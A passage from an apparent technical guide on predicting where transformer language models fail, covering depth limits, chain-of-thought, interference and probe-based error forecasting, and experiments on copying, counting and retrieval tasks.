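| Fact in the wrong layer | The model knows each fact separately and combines them when they are in the prompt, but not from memory |
| Shortcut | The model keeps its old answer after the prompt changes the middle fact, or fails when the names are invented |

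For any of these tests, the evaluator should first ask about each fact separately and keep only the questions for which the model gets every fact right. Otherwise, a missing fact will look like a failure to combine facts. The answers should also be hard to guess, since a model that always answers "London" will get some birthplaces right.

### How written steps lift the limit

With a chain of thought, the number of dependent steps can grow with the length of the text and isn't limited by the number of layers. Writing out steps also helps when a fact is stored too early in the network. For example, a model asked where a book's author was born may identify the author only after the layers that hold the birthplace. Once it has written the author's name, the next pass starts below those layers and can use them.

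Earlier arguments that written steps help relied on conjectures such as TC⁰ ≠ P. Chen and colleagues prove, without such a conjecture, that a single layer with *L* written steps can solve their task while a model of similar size with *L* layers and no written steps cannot.

To show how much a transformer can do this way, theorists use the written tokens to record a run of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step, and for the next step, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, the transformer

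1. adds up all the recorded movements to find where on the tape the machine is,
2. finds the last time the machine was at that place, and
3. reads the symbol it wrote there.

The number of steps a model writes out determines which problems it can solve. If that number grows in proportion to the length of the input, a transformer can compute every function that takes linear time, but none that takes more than quadratic time. Those functions require the number of steps to grow faster than the input.

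Writing out steps is also a slow substitute for depth. Sanford and colleagues prove that a single narrow layer needs at least *k* written tokens for *k* hops, and that *k* tokens are enough. Their six-layer model did 16 hops in one pass, whereas a narrow one-layer model would have to write 16 tokens. The lower bound applies only if the layer's total capacity in bits is below roughly N/k⁶, where N is the number of input tokens. For 131,072 tokens and two hops, that limit is about 2,000 bits, ignoring constants, and the example layer exceeds it with 65,536.

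Peng and colleagues also derive a minimum number of written steps for one layer, proportional to √(n/(H · d · p)). Their proof uses chains of √(n/(H · d · p))/100 lookups, which for the example layer is less than one lookup until *n* reaches about 655 million. Neither result gives a useful estimate of how many reasoning tokens a commercial model will need. Counting the dependent steps in the task is probably a better start.

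### Limits that remain on long reasoning

A long chain succeeds only if every step is right or the model corrects its mistakes. Small errors compound, as they do when a model adds up token lengths. If each step is 99.9% accurate, errors are independent and none are corrected, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds only 37% of the time.

The model must also reason correctly when its chain of thought is longer than any in its training. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning* examines this using C-RASP. Its main negative result is that a chain of thought over a fixed set of symbols solves only problems in TC⁰ if C-RASP can describe every step. Writing out steps lets a transformer express solutions to harder problems, but under the idealized training that C-RASP describes, it will not keep solving them at ever greater lengths. The paper predicts the same limit for RoPE and ALiBi, although the idealized training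 does not cover them.

The Turing machine construction shows where the difficulty lies. The model has to find a particular place on the tape, which resembles copying a text with repeated passages. It then has to find the latest symbol at that place, which is flip-flop again. The paper proposes a change of format for each:

- *Signposts.* Every place on the tape gets its own unique label, so the model can find it by matching the label.
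- *Value changes.* The model writes down a value only when it changes, and records both the old and the new one. It can then find the current value by counting.

Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the log contains 0→1, 1→0, 0→1. The cell changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, and 2 − 1 = 1, so its current value is 1. The model does not need to identify which change came last.

The paper proves that transformers with these formats and an unlimited supply of labels can learn to simulate any Turing machine at every length, again under idealized training. The chain grows only in proportion to the machine's running time. A real model has a limited vocabulary, but it needs only enough labels to fill its context window, which is also limited.

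Six-layer models with 25 million parameters learned to track shuffles of five objects by writing out steps. They were trained on lengths up to 30 and tested on lengths up to 60. Models that used signposts stayed accurate up to about 1.7 times the training length, and also recording value changes improved this further. Models that wrote ordinary steps did markedly worse on longer inputs. These results may be somewhat optimistic because they come from the three best runs for each format, selected using validation examples that included lengths beyond the training range.

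Signposts also generally improved accuracy in larger models that had no special training, with larger gains on longer problems. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B received five worked examples and then tracked shuffles or evaluated logical formulas with 10 to 30 elements. The signposts were ordinary numbers. Without them, the models sometimes scored below chance because they stopped following the instructions.

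These models are no longer current, and newer ones train on much longer reasoning. But the test is easy to repeat because it changes only the format. If numbering the items and logging each change makes long chains more reliable, the original failure came from how the model recorded intermediate states, not from its number of layers. This format is simple to define for cups, variables or account balances, but much harder to define for a legal argument, where it is unclear what counts as the "state".

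## Predicting failures from a model's internal representations

A model may correctly answer "When was the author of *1984* born?" and fail on another question of the same form, even if it knows all the facts involved. Both questions pass through the same layers, so the configuration file does not show which facts the model will be able to combine. Someone with the weights can instead run the model and examine the vectors inside it.

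In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use these vectors to predict which concepts a model will fail to combine, before anyone writes a question that combines them. Other methods need the question, but can predict a failure before the model starts to answer.

### Why concepts interfere

The model gpt-oss-120b represents each token with 2,880 numbers, so at most 2,880 directions can all be at right angles to one another. A language model needs far more concepts than that, and many researchers think that models store them in partly overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

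Overlap need not cause errors. Usually only a few concepts are active at once, and in that case an ideal decoder could recover their exact strengths even from overlapping directions. But this guarantee assumes that there is no noise. Lu and colleagues argue that the later layers of a real model decode imperfectly, so two concepts with similar directions interfere when a task needs both. They measure this with compositional interference:

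CI(C) = max_i (1 / |S|) · Σ_{j≠i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|

*C* is the combination of concepts, *S* is the set of directions that represent them, and *a_i* is one of these directions. With two directions, CI is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so it ranges from 0 when they are at right angles to 0.5 when they are parallel.

Suppose a tiny model has only two numbers per token and has to store two concepts, each with strength 1.

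| | Wide pair | Narrow pair |
|---|---|---|
| First concept | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second concept | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Angle | 74° | 16° |
| CI | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Sum that the next layer receives | (1.28, 0.96) | (1.96, 0.28) |
| Second concept's strength, decoded without noise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, after noise adds 0.1 to the second number | 1.10 | 1.36 |

The next layer decodes the second concept's strength by dividing the second number of the sum by 0.96 for the wide pair and by 0.28 for the narrow pair. The same noise therefore causes an error over three times as large for the narrow pair.

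### Tests on commands, two-step questions and ten languages

To score the question about *1984*, Lu and colleagues run the model on two simpler questions, who wrote the book and when George Orwell was born. They take one layer's vector at the last token of each question, subtract the average vector for similar prompts, and compute the interference between the two results. As in the tests for depth limits, they keep only questions for which the model gets both simpler parts right. Errors on the full questions could still come from too few layers or a fact stored in the wrong layer.

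For facts in other languages, they compare the vector of the English question with a set of directions taken from ordinary text in the target language, which gives a score without translating the question. They also train small transformers on SCAN, an artificial task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

In each test they rank the examples from highest to lowest interference and measure the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). For each failure in the list, precision is the share of failures among the examples ranked up to and including it, and PR-AUC is roughly the average of these shares. The baseline is the overall failure rate, which is about what a random order would score.

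| Test | Model | Failure rate | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, trained on 4% of commands | Width 12 | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| SCAN, trained on 8% of commands | Width 64 | 0.043 | 0.146 |
| Two-step questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
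| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

Interference beat the baseline in 29 of 30 combinations of model and language, with Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B the only exception. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese, may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese, in which case the angle to the English question would not matter. Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the result.

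The effects are consistent but mostly small. On two-step questions, the correlation between interference and correct answers in Llama-3.2-3B is −0.21, so interference accounts for about 4% of the variation. The ranking is most useful where failures are fairly rare, as with Dutch, because always predicting failure works poorly there.

Lu and colleagues also used SCAN to check whether interference only reflects the training data. In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated more strongly with errors than did the frequency of the concepts or how often they occurred together. They then compared 75 models trained on identical data with different random starting weights, to test whether interference captures something specific to each model. On average, a model's own interference ranking predicted its errors better than about 41 of the other models' 74 rankings did, only slightly more than the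 37 expected by chance. Much of what interference measures therefore seems to be common to models trained on the same data.

### Some failures must come first

Lu and colleagues' method requires testing some of the combined inputs, although they describe it as predicting failures without doing so. The interference score needs no such tests, but they choose which layer to use on a validation set of 10% of the examples. A forecaster has to run these combined questions and see which ones fail before ranking the other 90%.

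Always using a middle layer could avoid this, but it might miss the best layer by some distance. The best layer on the validation set was layer 13 of 27 for two-step questions in Llama-3.2-3B, but layer 37 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B.

Subtracting the averages matters even more. Without it, PR-AUC on Llama's two-step questions fell from 0.873 to 0.778, slightly below the baseline, and the correlation went from negative to +0.18. Different kinds of questions have different typical angles and failure rates, so pooling them hides the pattern within each kind. For Llama, Lu and colleagues identified the kinds by looking at plots of the vectors. For the other models they used an automatic clustering method, which is easier to reproduce.

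The theory could explain the failures, but the evidence for it is correlational. Lu and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would involve pushing two overlapping vectors apart inside the model and checking whether the model then answers correctly.

### How likely the text is

Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, predict errors from the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of the question itself. Their starting point is that people slow down at unexpected words, and that models tend to do better on likely text. The basic measure is surprisal:

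surprisal(t_i) = −log₂ P(t_i | earlier tokens)

A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Besides surprisal, Mi and colleagues use three measures: the entropy of the model's predictions at each position, a version of surprisal that penalizes spread-out predictions, and how much each token helps to predict the next. They train a classifier to predict errors from all four measures, using examples that the model got right or wrong.

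They tested seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on five datasets of figurative language. Most of the questions ask whether a phrase is literal or figurative. The datasets mark the phrase, so some features cover only that phrase and the words around it.

Mi and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of predicted errors that are real with the share of real errors that the classifier catches. Simpler measures, such as average log probability, often scored 0 on the larger models. For Qwen2.5-14B on ConMeC, a dataset of common nouns that stand for something else, such as "glass" for the wine in it, the new features raised F1 from 0 to 40.4.

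This looks like a large gain, but a classifier that predicts an error every time would score higher. If *e* is the model's error rate, that classifier gets

F1 = 2e / (1 + e)

Qwen2.5-14B is wrong on 37.7% of the ConMeC questions, so labeling every answer wrong would give an F1 score of 54.8. Mi and colleagues do not report this baseline. Their fullest set of features, with a small neural network as the classifier, beats it in only 3 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, all on idioms. The largest margin is for Llama-3.2-3B (76.2 against 61.0), but the same network also scores 76.2 there using only average log probability.

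F1 also depends on the cut-off between "error" and "no error", so the low scores do not prove that the features are useless. But they are weak evidence that the features work, and even weaker evidence that the models misread these sentences from the start, because a sentence with improbable words may just be of a kind that was rare in training.

### Probes on the vectors before the answer

By the time a model writes its first token, it has already computed vectors for the whole question. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from one of these vectors whether the answer will be right. The probe in *No Answer Needed* by Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) is about as simple as possible. It averages the vectors of questions that the model got right and of those it got wrong, and scores a new vector *h* by its position along the line between the two averages:

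w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here *μ* is the midpoint of the two averages. Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematics and programming questions. The largest dataset, MATH, provided 6,000 training examples. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) used nine medical datasets and five reading comprehension datasets. All three groups compared their probes with classifiers that use only the question's text.

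| Questions | Model | Probe | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Which country a city is in, after training on trivia | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| School word problems (GSM8K), after training on trivia | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, low reasoning | gpt-oss-20b | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, high reasoning | gpt-oss-20b | 0.64 | 0.58 |
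| Programming | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Medicine, new dataset | Gemma-3-4B | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Reading comprehension, new dataset | Gemma-3-4B | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Probes usually beat the text-only classifiers, so the vectors contain information about the model's chance of answering correctly that is hard to get from the question's wording. The margin varies a lot, and on programming questions the text-only classifiers sometimes did just as well.

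Even a probe with a modest AUROC can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to send each MATH question to one of five models or reasoning settings, weighing the chance of success against the price. This matched the 92% accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning for about 30% of the cost.

More reasoning seems to make success harder to predict in advance, as one would expect if the result depends on text the model has not yet written. But the fall in average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64 for gpt-oss-20b overstates the effect, because one of the three datasets averaged has only 30 questions, and at high reasoning the model got just two of them wrong. On the 5,000 test questions of MATH, the AUROC stayed at about 0.85. The fall from 0.79 to 0.69 on 2,975 questions from the AMC, another American mathematics competition, is better evidence.

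### Probes on new kinds of question

A probe is less reliable on questions unlike those it was trained on. Across six models, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe reached 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as "5 plus 2" but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K. Probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on GSM8K did better, reaching 0.77 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vectors therefore contain a signal about word problems, but the direction the trivia probe learned captures little of it.

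Jafar and colleagues measured the loss more systematically. When they trained a probe on one medical dataset and tested it on another, the average AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558. Between reading comprehension datasets, it fell from 0.759 to 0.709. Probes trained on medicine and tested on reading comprehension, or the reverse, did no better than guessing.

Training the probe on several datasets at once helped, and so did giving it fewer inputs. Using a random 250 of the 2,560 numbers in each vector raised the average AUROC on new medical datasets from 0.627 to 0.678. A probe that uses all the numbers can apparently learn the topic or style of its training questions, which doesn't help it predict errors on other datasets. All of these figures come from one small model, and three of the medical test sets contained ten errors or fewer.

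A probe also does not distinguish structural blind spots from missing facts. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, the trivia probe scored Darwin's and Einstein's highest. It gave very low scores to questions that the model answered with "I don't know". The probe seems to measure mainly whether the model has learned about the person. None of the three papers tests letter counting or very long inputs.

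### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Earliest use | Explanation or correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional interference | Weights, examples of each separate concept, and results for about 10% of the combinations | Before anyone writes the other combined questions | Offers a mechanism that nobody has tested directly |
| Likelihood of the text | The actual question, the probabilities of its tokens, and examples of right and wrong answers | Once the model has processed the question | Correlation |
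| Probe | The actual question, the weights, and examples of right and wrong answers | Once the model has processed the question | Correlation |

Interference suits cases where combined questions are expensive to produce, as with professional translation, and the forecaster wants to know which to produce first. If the questions already exist and the weights are available, there is better evidence for using a probe than for using the likelihood of the text. The likelihood method doesn't require internal vectors, so it could in principle work on a closed model, but only if the company's interface returns probabilities for the words of the prompt. Mi and colleagues tested only open models.

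A forecaster using a probe on a suspected structural blind spot should apply the same filter for known facts as Lu and colleagues, train the probe on examples that include failures of that kind, and test it on new topics and wording. If a text-only classifier then does as well as the probe, the vectors add nothing to the forecast.

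## Testing a forecast on the trained model

A forecast drawn from a tokenizer, a configuration file or a probe still needs to be tested on the model itself, and many forecasts are too vague to test. A typical example is "This model will struggle to copy long, repetitive text." If the model copies 300 tokens correctly, the forecaster can say the text was too short, and if it makes one mistake in 3,000 tokens, the forecaster can claim to have been right.

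### Writing a forecast that can fail

To avoid this, the forecaster writes down what should happen, and which result would count against the forecast, before running the model. An entry for copying could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | While copying, the model finds its place by matching the last few tokens it wrote. In repetitive text, these match in several places. |
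| Affected inputs | Strings of 1,000 a's and b's that repeat a block of ten letters, with 1% of the letters flipped at random (about 90% of the blocks stay intact) |
| Expected result | At least 20 percentage points fewer perfect copies than for the control |
| Matched control | The same strings with 20% of the letters flipped (about 11% of the blocks stay intact) |
| Rival predictor | Length alone, which predicts no difference |
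| Conditions | No reasoning, no tools, always the most probable next token, one token per letter, 200 strings of each kind |
| Counts against it | A difference of less than 20 points |

The forecast needs separate lines for the mechanism and the expected result because one can be right without the other. For example, ALiBi models have the zero attention weights that Schröder and colleagues predicted, but removing the zeros did not improve accuracy.

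Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like this one in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*. They kept the length at 1,000 and varied how many blocks survived the flips. In all three models they tested, and at all four block lengths, perfect copies became rarer as more blocks survived. Length was constant, so it can't explain the trend. On other repetitive strings, however, the accuracy of models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell as the strings grew longer, often to well below 50%.

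Every entry should list length as a rival explanation, because small errors add up over a long copy or chain of thought. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this to explain why transcription seems to break down suddenly beyond a certain length. If each token has an independent 0.2% chance of an error, 82% of copies are perfect at 100 tokens, 37% at 500 and 14% at 1,000. An evaluator who tested only at 100 and 1,000 tokens could mistake accumulated errors for a limit in the model's design.

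If the design implies a definite threshold, the entry should state it. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small models with an encoding that records each token's distance from a marker as its remainders after division by the primes 5, 7, 11 and 13. These remainders distinguish 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 distances before the pattern repeats. The models copied almost perfectly up to about that length, and accuracy on random and moderately repetitive strings dropped sharply just beyond it.

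Few designs give such an exact number, but no test can refute a forecast without a threshold. Zetzsche and colleagues mention that transformers might succeed on capped PARITY after seeing an astronomically large sample, which would reconcile the theory with the failures, though a forecaster could say the same about any failure.

The result depends on the test conditions as much as on the threshold. A model that can run code can copy a string exactly with one command, but reasoning doesn't automatically make a forecast wrong. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, C-RASP can't copy long strings with repeats even with a chain of thought. If the model samples its tokens at random, the evaluator also has to run each prompt several times.

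Finally, the test should include inputs predicted to be safe, as Land and Bartolo did when they also prompted OLMo with the tokens not on their shortlist.

### Ten tasks and two scores

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested C-RASP forecasts on pretrained models, using five tasks with two directions each. In the retrieval tasks, the model sees a string and a query symbol and must return the symbol next to the query symbol in the string. Under the theory, six of the ten task versions should extend to longer inputs because a C-RASP program exists for them, and the other four should not.

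| Task | Example: left or backward / right or forward | Program exists | GPT-2, fine-tuned, on longer inputs | Prompted models, right or forward version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor of a symbol that occurs once | "a7b", query 7: a / b | Yes | Perfect | Fairly good |
| Neighbor of its first occurrence | "a7b7c", query 7: a / b | Yes | Perfect | Poor |
| Neighbor of its last occurrence | "a7b7c", query 7: b / c | No | Makes errors | Poor |
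| Copying without repeats | "a7b": b7a / a7b | Yes | Perfect | Almost perfect |
| Copying with repeats | "a7b7c": c7b7a / a7b7c | No | Makes errors | Almost perfect |

The first score comes from fine-tuning GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens and testing it on inputs of 101 to 200. Only runs that fitted the training data completely counted. In the retrieval tests, every occurrence of the query symbol was in the first half of the string, so the model had to look far back. The pass mark was 100%, on the grounds that a model with a correct general method should make no errors. The main text implies that this experiment left out copying with repeats, but the results figure includes that task and the appendix gives its training data and settings.

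All ten outcomes matched the forecast, which is a good score but less impressive than it sounds, because the theory treats the two directions alike and so makes only five separate forecasts. Someone who knew that two of the five would fail, and picked the two at random, would be right one time in ten. Researchers already knew that small transformers had trouble with repeated copying and with flip-flop, which is essentially the last-occurrence task. The new finding is that pretraining on ordinary text had not removed these limits, at least in one fairly old model.

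GPT-2 uses absolute positional encodings, which the theorem covers. For RoPE, which it does not cover, Veitsman and colleagues trained small models from scratch. The results again matched the forecast, except that models trained directly on copying without repeats did not extend perfectly to longer strings. They got a perfect result by running the retrieval models once for each symbol of the copy. This shows that RoPE models can express a solution, but it doesn't show that training on copying finds one.

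The second score comes from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, prompted with instructions or examples and given no further training. The strings had 10 to 50 tokens. The forecast was much less accurate for these models. They copied repeated symbols almost perfectly, although the theory predicts failure on this task, and they were poor at finding the neighbor of a first occurrence, where it predicts success.

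Neither result refutes the theory, because the conditions differ from those it assumes. Fifty-token strings are far shorter than the inputs these models were pretrained on, so they are not "longer inputs" in the theorem's sense. The guarantee of success also applies only to models trained on the task. GPT-2 learned the first-occurrence task perfectly after such training, which shows that the design can express the solution and that training can produce it, but larger models given only a prompt failed. A forecast for prompted models therefore also needs evidence that pretraining taught the skill and that the prompt brings it out.

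### Copying errors in longer passages

Fifty tokens may have been too few to expose the problem with repeats, so Veitsman and colleagues asked the models to copy passages of about 500 tokens of placeholder Latin, with shuffled words and repeated sentences. As a control, they used passages of similar length from new research papers. Even the smaller models copied these without mistakes.

The models made errors on the Latin, almost always starting at an ambiguous token, one that is followed by different tokens elsewhere in the passage. In one example, the source text ended with "tempora magnam". Earlier in the passage, "velit" had come after "magnam", so the model continued with "velit neque" and then repeated a whole sentence. We would expect this error from a model that finds its place by matching recent text.

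The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. The fair baseline for how often errors would start at ambiguous tokens by chance is the share of positions those tokens fill. That share is probably well over half, even though only about 32 of the 72 distinct tokens in a typical passage were ambiguous, because common tokens have more opportunities to appear before different words. The Latin is also less predictable than a research paper, which could cause errors by itself. An evaluator could separate these influences by comparing two Latin passages with the same words, only one of which repeats long phrases.

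They also tried a more practical task with Git, a program that records changes to software as a list of "commits". The models received 10 to 25 commits, newest first, and had to list them either in the same order, to undo them, or in reverse, to apply them to another version. The Llama models were almost perfect when keeping the same order and did worse when reversing it. The Qwen models were right at most 10% of the time even with five commits, so the comparison covers only one family of models.

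### An asymmetry that the theory did not predict

The Git result fits a wider pattern. Every prompted model did better with the symbol to the right of the query than with the one to the left, and better at copying forward than backward. Under C-RASP, both directions are equally hard. The gap remained when the prompt contained only examples, so the words "left" and "right" did not cause it.

The explanation involves two kinds of attention head. Suppose the string "a7b" comes first and the model then sees the query "7".

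1. A *previous-token head* stores at each position the token before it. The position of "b" now also holds "7", and the position of "7" holds "a".
2. An *induction head* at the query looks for a position where the stored token is "7". It finds "b" and copies it, which gives the neighbor on the right.
3. An *anti-induction head* looks for an earlier "7" itself and copies the token stored there. This is "a", the neighbor on the left.

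To test this, Veitsman and colleagues blocked the connections that each kind of head uses. Blocking induction heads ruined forward copying and hardly affected backward copying, and blocking anti-induction heads did the reverse. In fine-tuned models, blocking the relevant heads reduced accuracy to zero, while blocking the others did not change it. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads, and after fine-tuning the gap between forward and backward copying largely disappeared.

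This is strong evidence that the heads cause this behavior. Pretraining probably favors induction heads because predicting what followed an earlier word helps more often in ordinary text than recalling what came before it, but the researchers did not examine the training text. Nobody could have predicted the gap from the configuration file, since the design allows both kinds of head.

### Scores need a baseline

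Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, scored seven theories on 19 tasks. They trained small transformers from scratch, tested some of them on inputs up to eight times longer than in training, and prompted five pretrained models with reasoning switched off. To make tasks comparable, they corrected each accuracy *a* for the accuracy *b* that guessing would give:

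normalized accuracy = (a − b) / (1 − b)

A model passed if its accuracy, corrected for guessing, reached 90% at the largest size. On a yes-or-no question, where guessing is right 50% of the time, a raw accuracy of 90% is corrected to 80% and fails.

The table gives the number of correct forecasts for two of the theories. The last column, calculated from the outcomes that Altabaa and colleagues list, gives the score for predicting failure every time.

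| Test | C-RASP | TC⁰ | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, same sizes as in training | 16 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 11 of 19 |
| Small models, longer inputs | 13 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Pretrained models without reasoning | 12 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP clearly improves forecasts for small models trained on one task. For pretrained models it does worse than the trivial forecast, because these models passed only two of the 17 tasks. TC⁰ does badly throughout, as expected of an upper bound. GPT-5 solved most of the task settings with reasoning turned on, so a forecast of failure that didn't mention reasoning would be right or wrong depending on that setting.

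The score also depends on the rule for passing. On longer inputs, a task counted as solved if any one of 135 trained models passed (27 configurations with five runs each). Only one model passed on matching one type of bracket at unlimited depth, so C-RASP's prediction of success was scored as correct. Training can find a solution to this task, but a developer who trains one model should expect it to fail.

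The C-RASP forecast was wrong for some models on a task very similar to retrieving the symbol immediately after the last occurrence of a given symbol. GPT-2 failed to extend this task to longer inputs, as predicted, but Altabaa and colleagues succeeded with 5 of their 27 configurations, all of which used relative positional encodings. GPT-2 uses absolute encodings, and its test was also harder because the symbol it needed was always far back. The lack of a C-RASP program is therefore a weaker reason to predict failure when the model does not use absolute encodings or the relevant token is usually close.

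### A tokenizer forecast that failed

Suppose a forecaster predicts that a model will miscount the items in a list more often when the items split into many tokens. This sounds plausible because the model has to work out which tokens belong together. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked them to reply with only the number of items. Some lists contained common English words and others random strings of letters and digits. With Qwen's tokenizer, an example list of 11 common words took 11 tokens, while one of 11 random strings took 49.

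All seven models were more accurate on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The results for Qwen2.5-32B show that the rival predictor, length, fails too:

| Items in the list | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| Random strings | 100% | 55% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% |

Each cell covers only 20 lists, but the swings in accuracy are far too large to be chance. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as lists grow, which it should if attention thinned out over longer lists. The errors also differ by model. Qwen tends to replace an odd number with an even neighbor, such as 12 for 11. Llama 3.1-70B usually answers too low, and OLMo 2-32B concentrates its errors on a few numbers in the middle of the range.

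The models usually still represented the correct count when they answered wrongly. A simple probe could read it from the last layer in 85% to 96% of these cases, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Post-training seems to widen the gap between even and odd lists. On common words, the gap was 47 percentage points in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B and 77 points in the version trained to follow instructions. Both versions have the same design, so a forecaster would need to run the model to find this difference.

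The forecast that lists with more tokens per item would be harder to count was wrong for every model on these lists. This does not prove that splitting never harms counting, because random strings are easier to tell apart than common words, which could outweigh the harm from extra tokens.

### Changing one stage at a time

A matched control can show that a forecast picked the right inputs. To find out why the model fails on them, the evaluator can use Boman's test of changing a single stage, which also works for stages other than the tokenizer.

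The cleanest way to test a forecast about tokenization is to give the model the same text split into different tokens, as Zheng and colleagues did with long sums. The list experiment changed the words along with the tokens, so it can't isolate the effect of the split.

Wen and colleagues changed the positional encoding from ordinary RoPE to 2D-RoPE, which numbers each token by row and column and starts a new row at every line break. In ordinary RoPE, the distance from a copied token back to its source depends on the length of the text, so the model has to compute a new distance for every input. In 2D-RoPE, if the copy starts on a new line, each token's source is in the row above, at a fixed column offset. Twelve-layer models trained with 2D-RoPE on strings of up to 100 tokens copied perfectly at 100 times that length, while models with standard encodings did much worse.

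Replacing the line break with another separator removed most of the advantage, which is further evidence that the row and column numbers caused it. Qwen3-8B, which uses ordinary RoPE, still failed after fine-tuning on the same copying data as the larger 2D-RoPE models, so training on the task alone did not solve the problem. Because a new encoding requires new training, this test shows what a design makes easy to learn, but it cannot diagnose one finished model the way a different split can.

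To test whether the decoding rule causes an error, the evaluator keeps the model's scores and changes only how the software picks a token. For a list of 11 items, Ait Hou and colleagues supplied the first digit of the answer, "1", and read Qwen2.5-32B's probabilities for the second digit. The model gave "2" a probability of 88.5% and the correct "1" only 11.1%. Random sampling would sometimes produce the right answer, but the decoding rule did not cause the error, because the model had already scored the wrong digit higher.

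**Written steps.** Accuracy rose to between 97% and 100% when Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2-27B and OLMo 2-32B were prompted to write out the items before giving the number. The weights did not change, so these models can count such lists if they write out the items first. To test whether the content of the steps matters, Boman suggests comparing the model's own steps with three substitutes: correct steps, steps with one small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. If irrelevant text helps just as much, the model may only have needed more forward passes.

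**Internal computation.** Changing a model's internal computation can be the most specific test, but the results are easy to misread. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of one late layer's feed-forward part by −0.5. In a trial with eight errors, this seemed to fix about 69% of Gemma's mistakes on odd lists. When they used all 112 such errors, choosing the layer on one half and measuring the effect on the other, the figure fell to 5.5%. For Qwen2.5-32B it was 20%, but across the whole test the change fixed 84 answers and broke 182, a net loss that an evaluator would miss by counting only repaired answers.

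They also wrote down a rule in advance for when this change should work. It predicted almost no effect on Mistral-Small-24B, but the measured rate was 28%. This result rules out a pattern that had looked convincing in the models used to find it.

### Why a failure does not prove a limit of the design

A model may fail where a theory predicts for a different reason than the theory gives. C-RASP and several other theories correctly predict failure on PARITY, and Altabaa and colleagues' four-layer models did fail. But even on eight-bit strings, the models got only 50% to 59% of their 65,536 training examples right. There are only 256 such strings, so a table could hold all the answers. A limit that applies only to long inputs can't explain this, so the obstacle was training. The same models couldn't learn to tell whether a graph contains a given connection until the researchers gave them feedback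 on every connection instead of only on the final answer.

Copying is a harder case because the observed errors closely resemble a proven limit. Guo and colleagues found that frontier models copy random letters almost flawlessly but sometimes write far too much, or stop early, when the text contains long runs of one letter. They also prove that certain transformers must behave like this. If such a model adds up its attention weights one by one with limited precision, rounding eventually erases the effect of each further copy of the same token. After that point, another "a" doesn't change the model's prediction, so a model that has correctly written the last "a" will write another and keep going.

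The commercial models' overruns are compatible with a limit, with poor training, or with both. The theorem doesn't settle which, because it covers only models with no positional encoding and models that compute ALiBi in one particular way, and most current open models use RoPE. Small RoPE models in the same study also failed on long runs, even at lengths they had trained on. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy every string of two symbols up to a length that depends on how large its weights may grow.

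To attribute a failure to the design, an evaluator needs a proof that covers the model's actual encoding, precision and input length. Without one, the best evidence is a failure that persists across training runs, data and model sizes, and disappears when only the suspected part of the design changes. The copying experiments with 2D-RoPE come close to this standard, but ordinary RoPE can also express the right solution, so they show only that ordinary RoPE makes it hard to learn.

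## Teaching a model to flag its own blind spots

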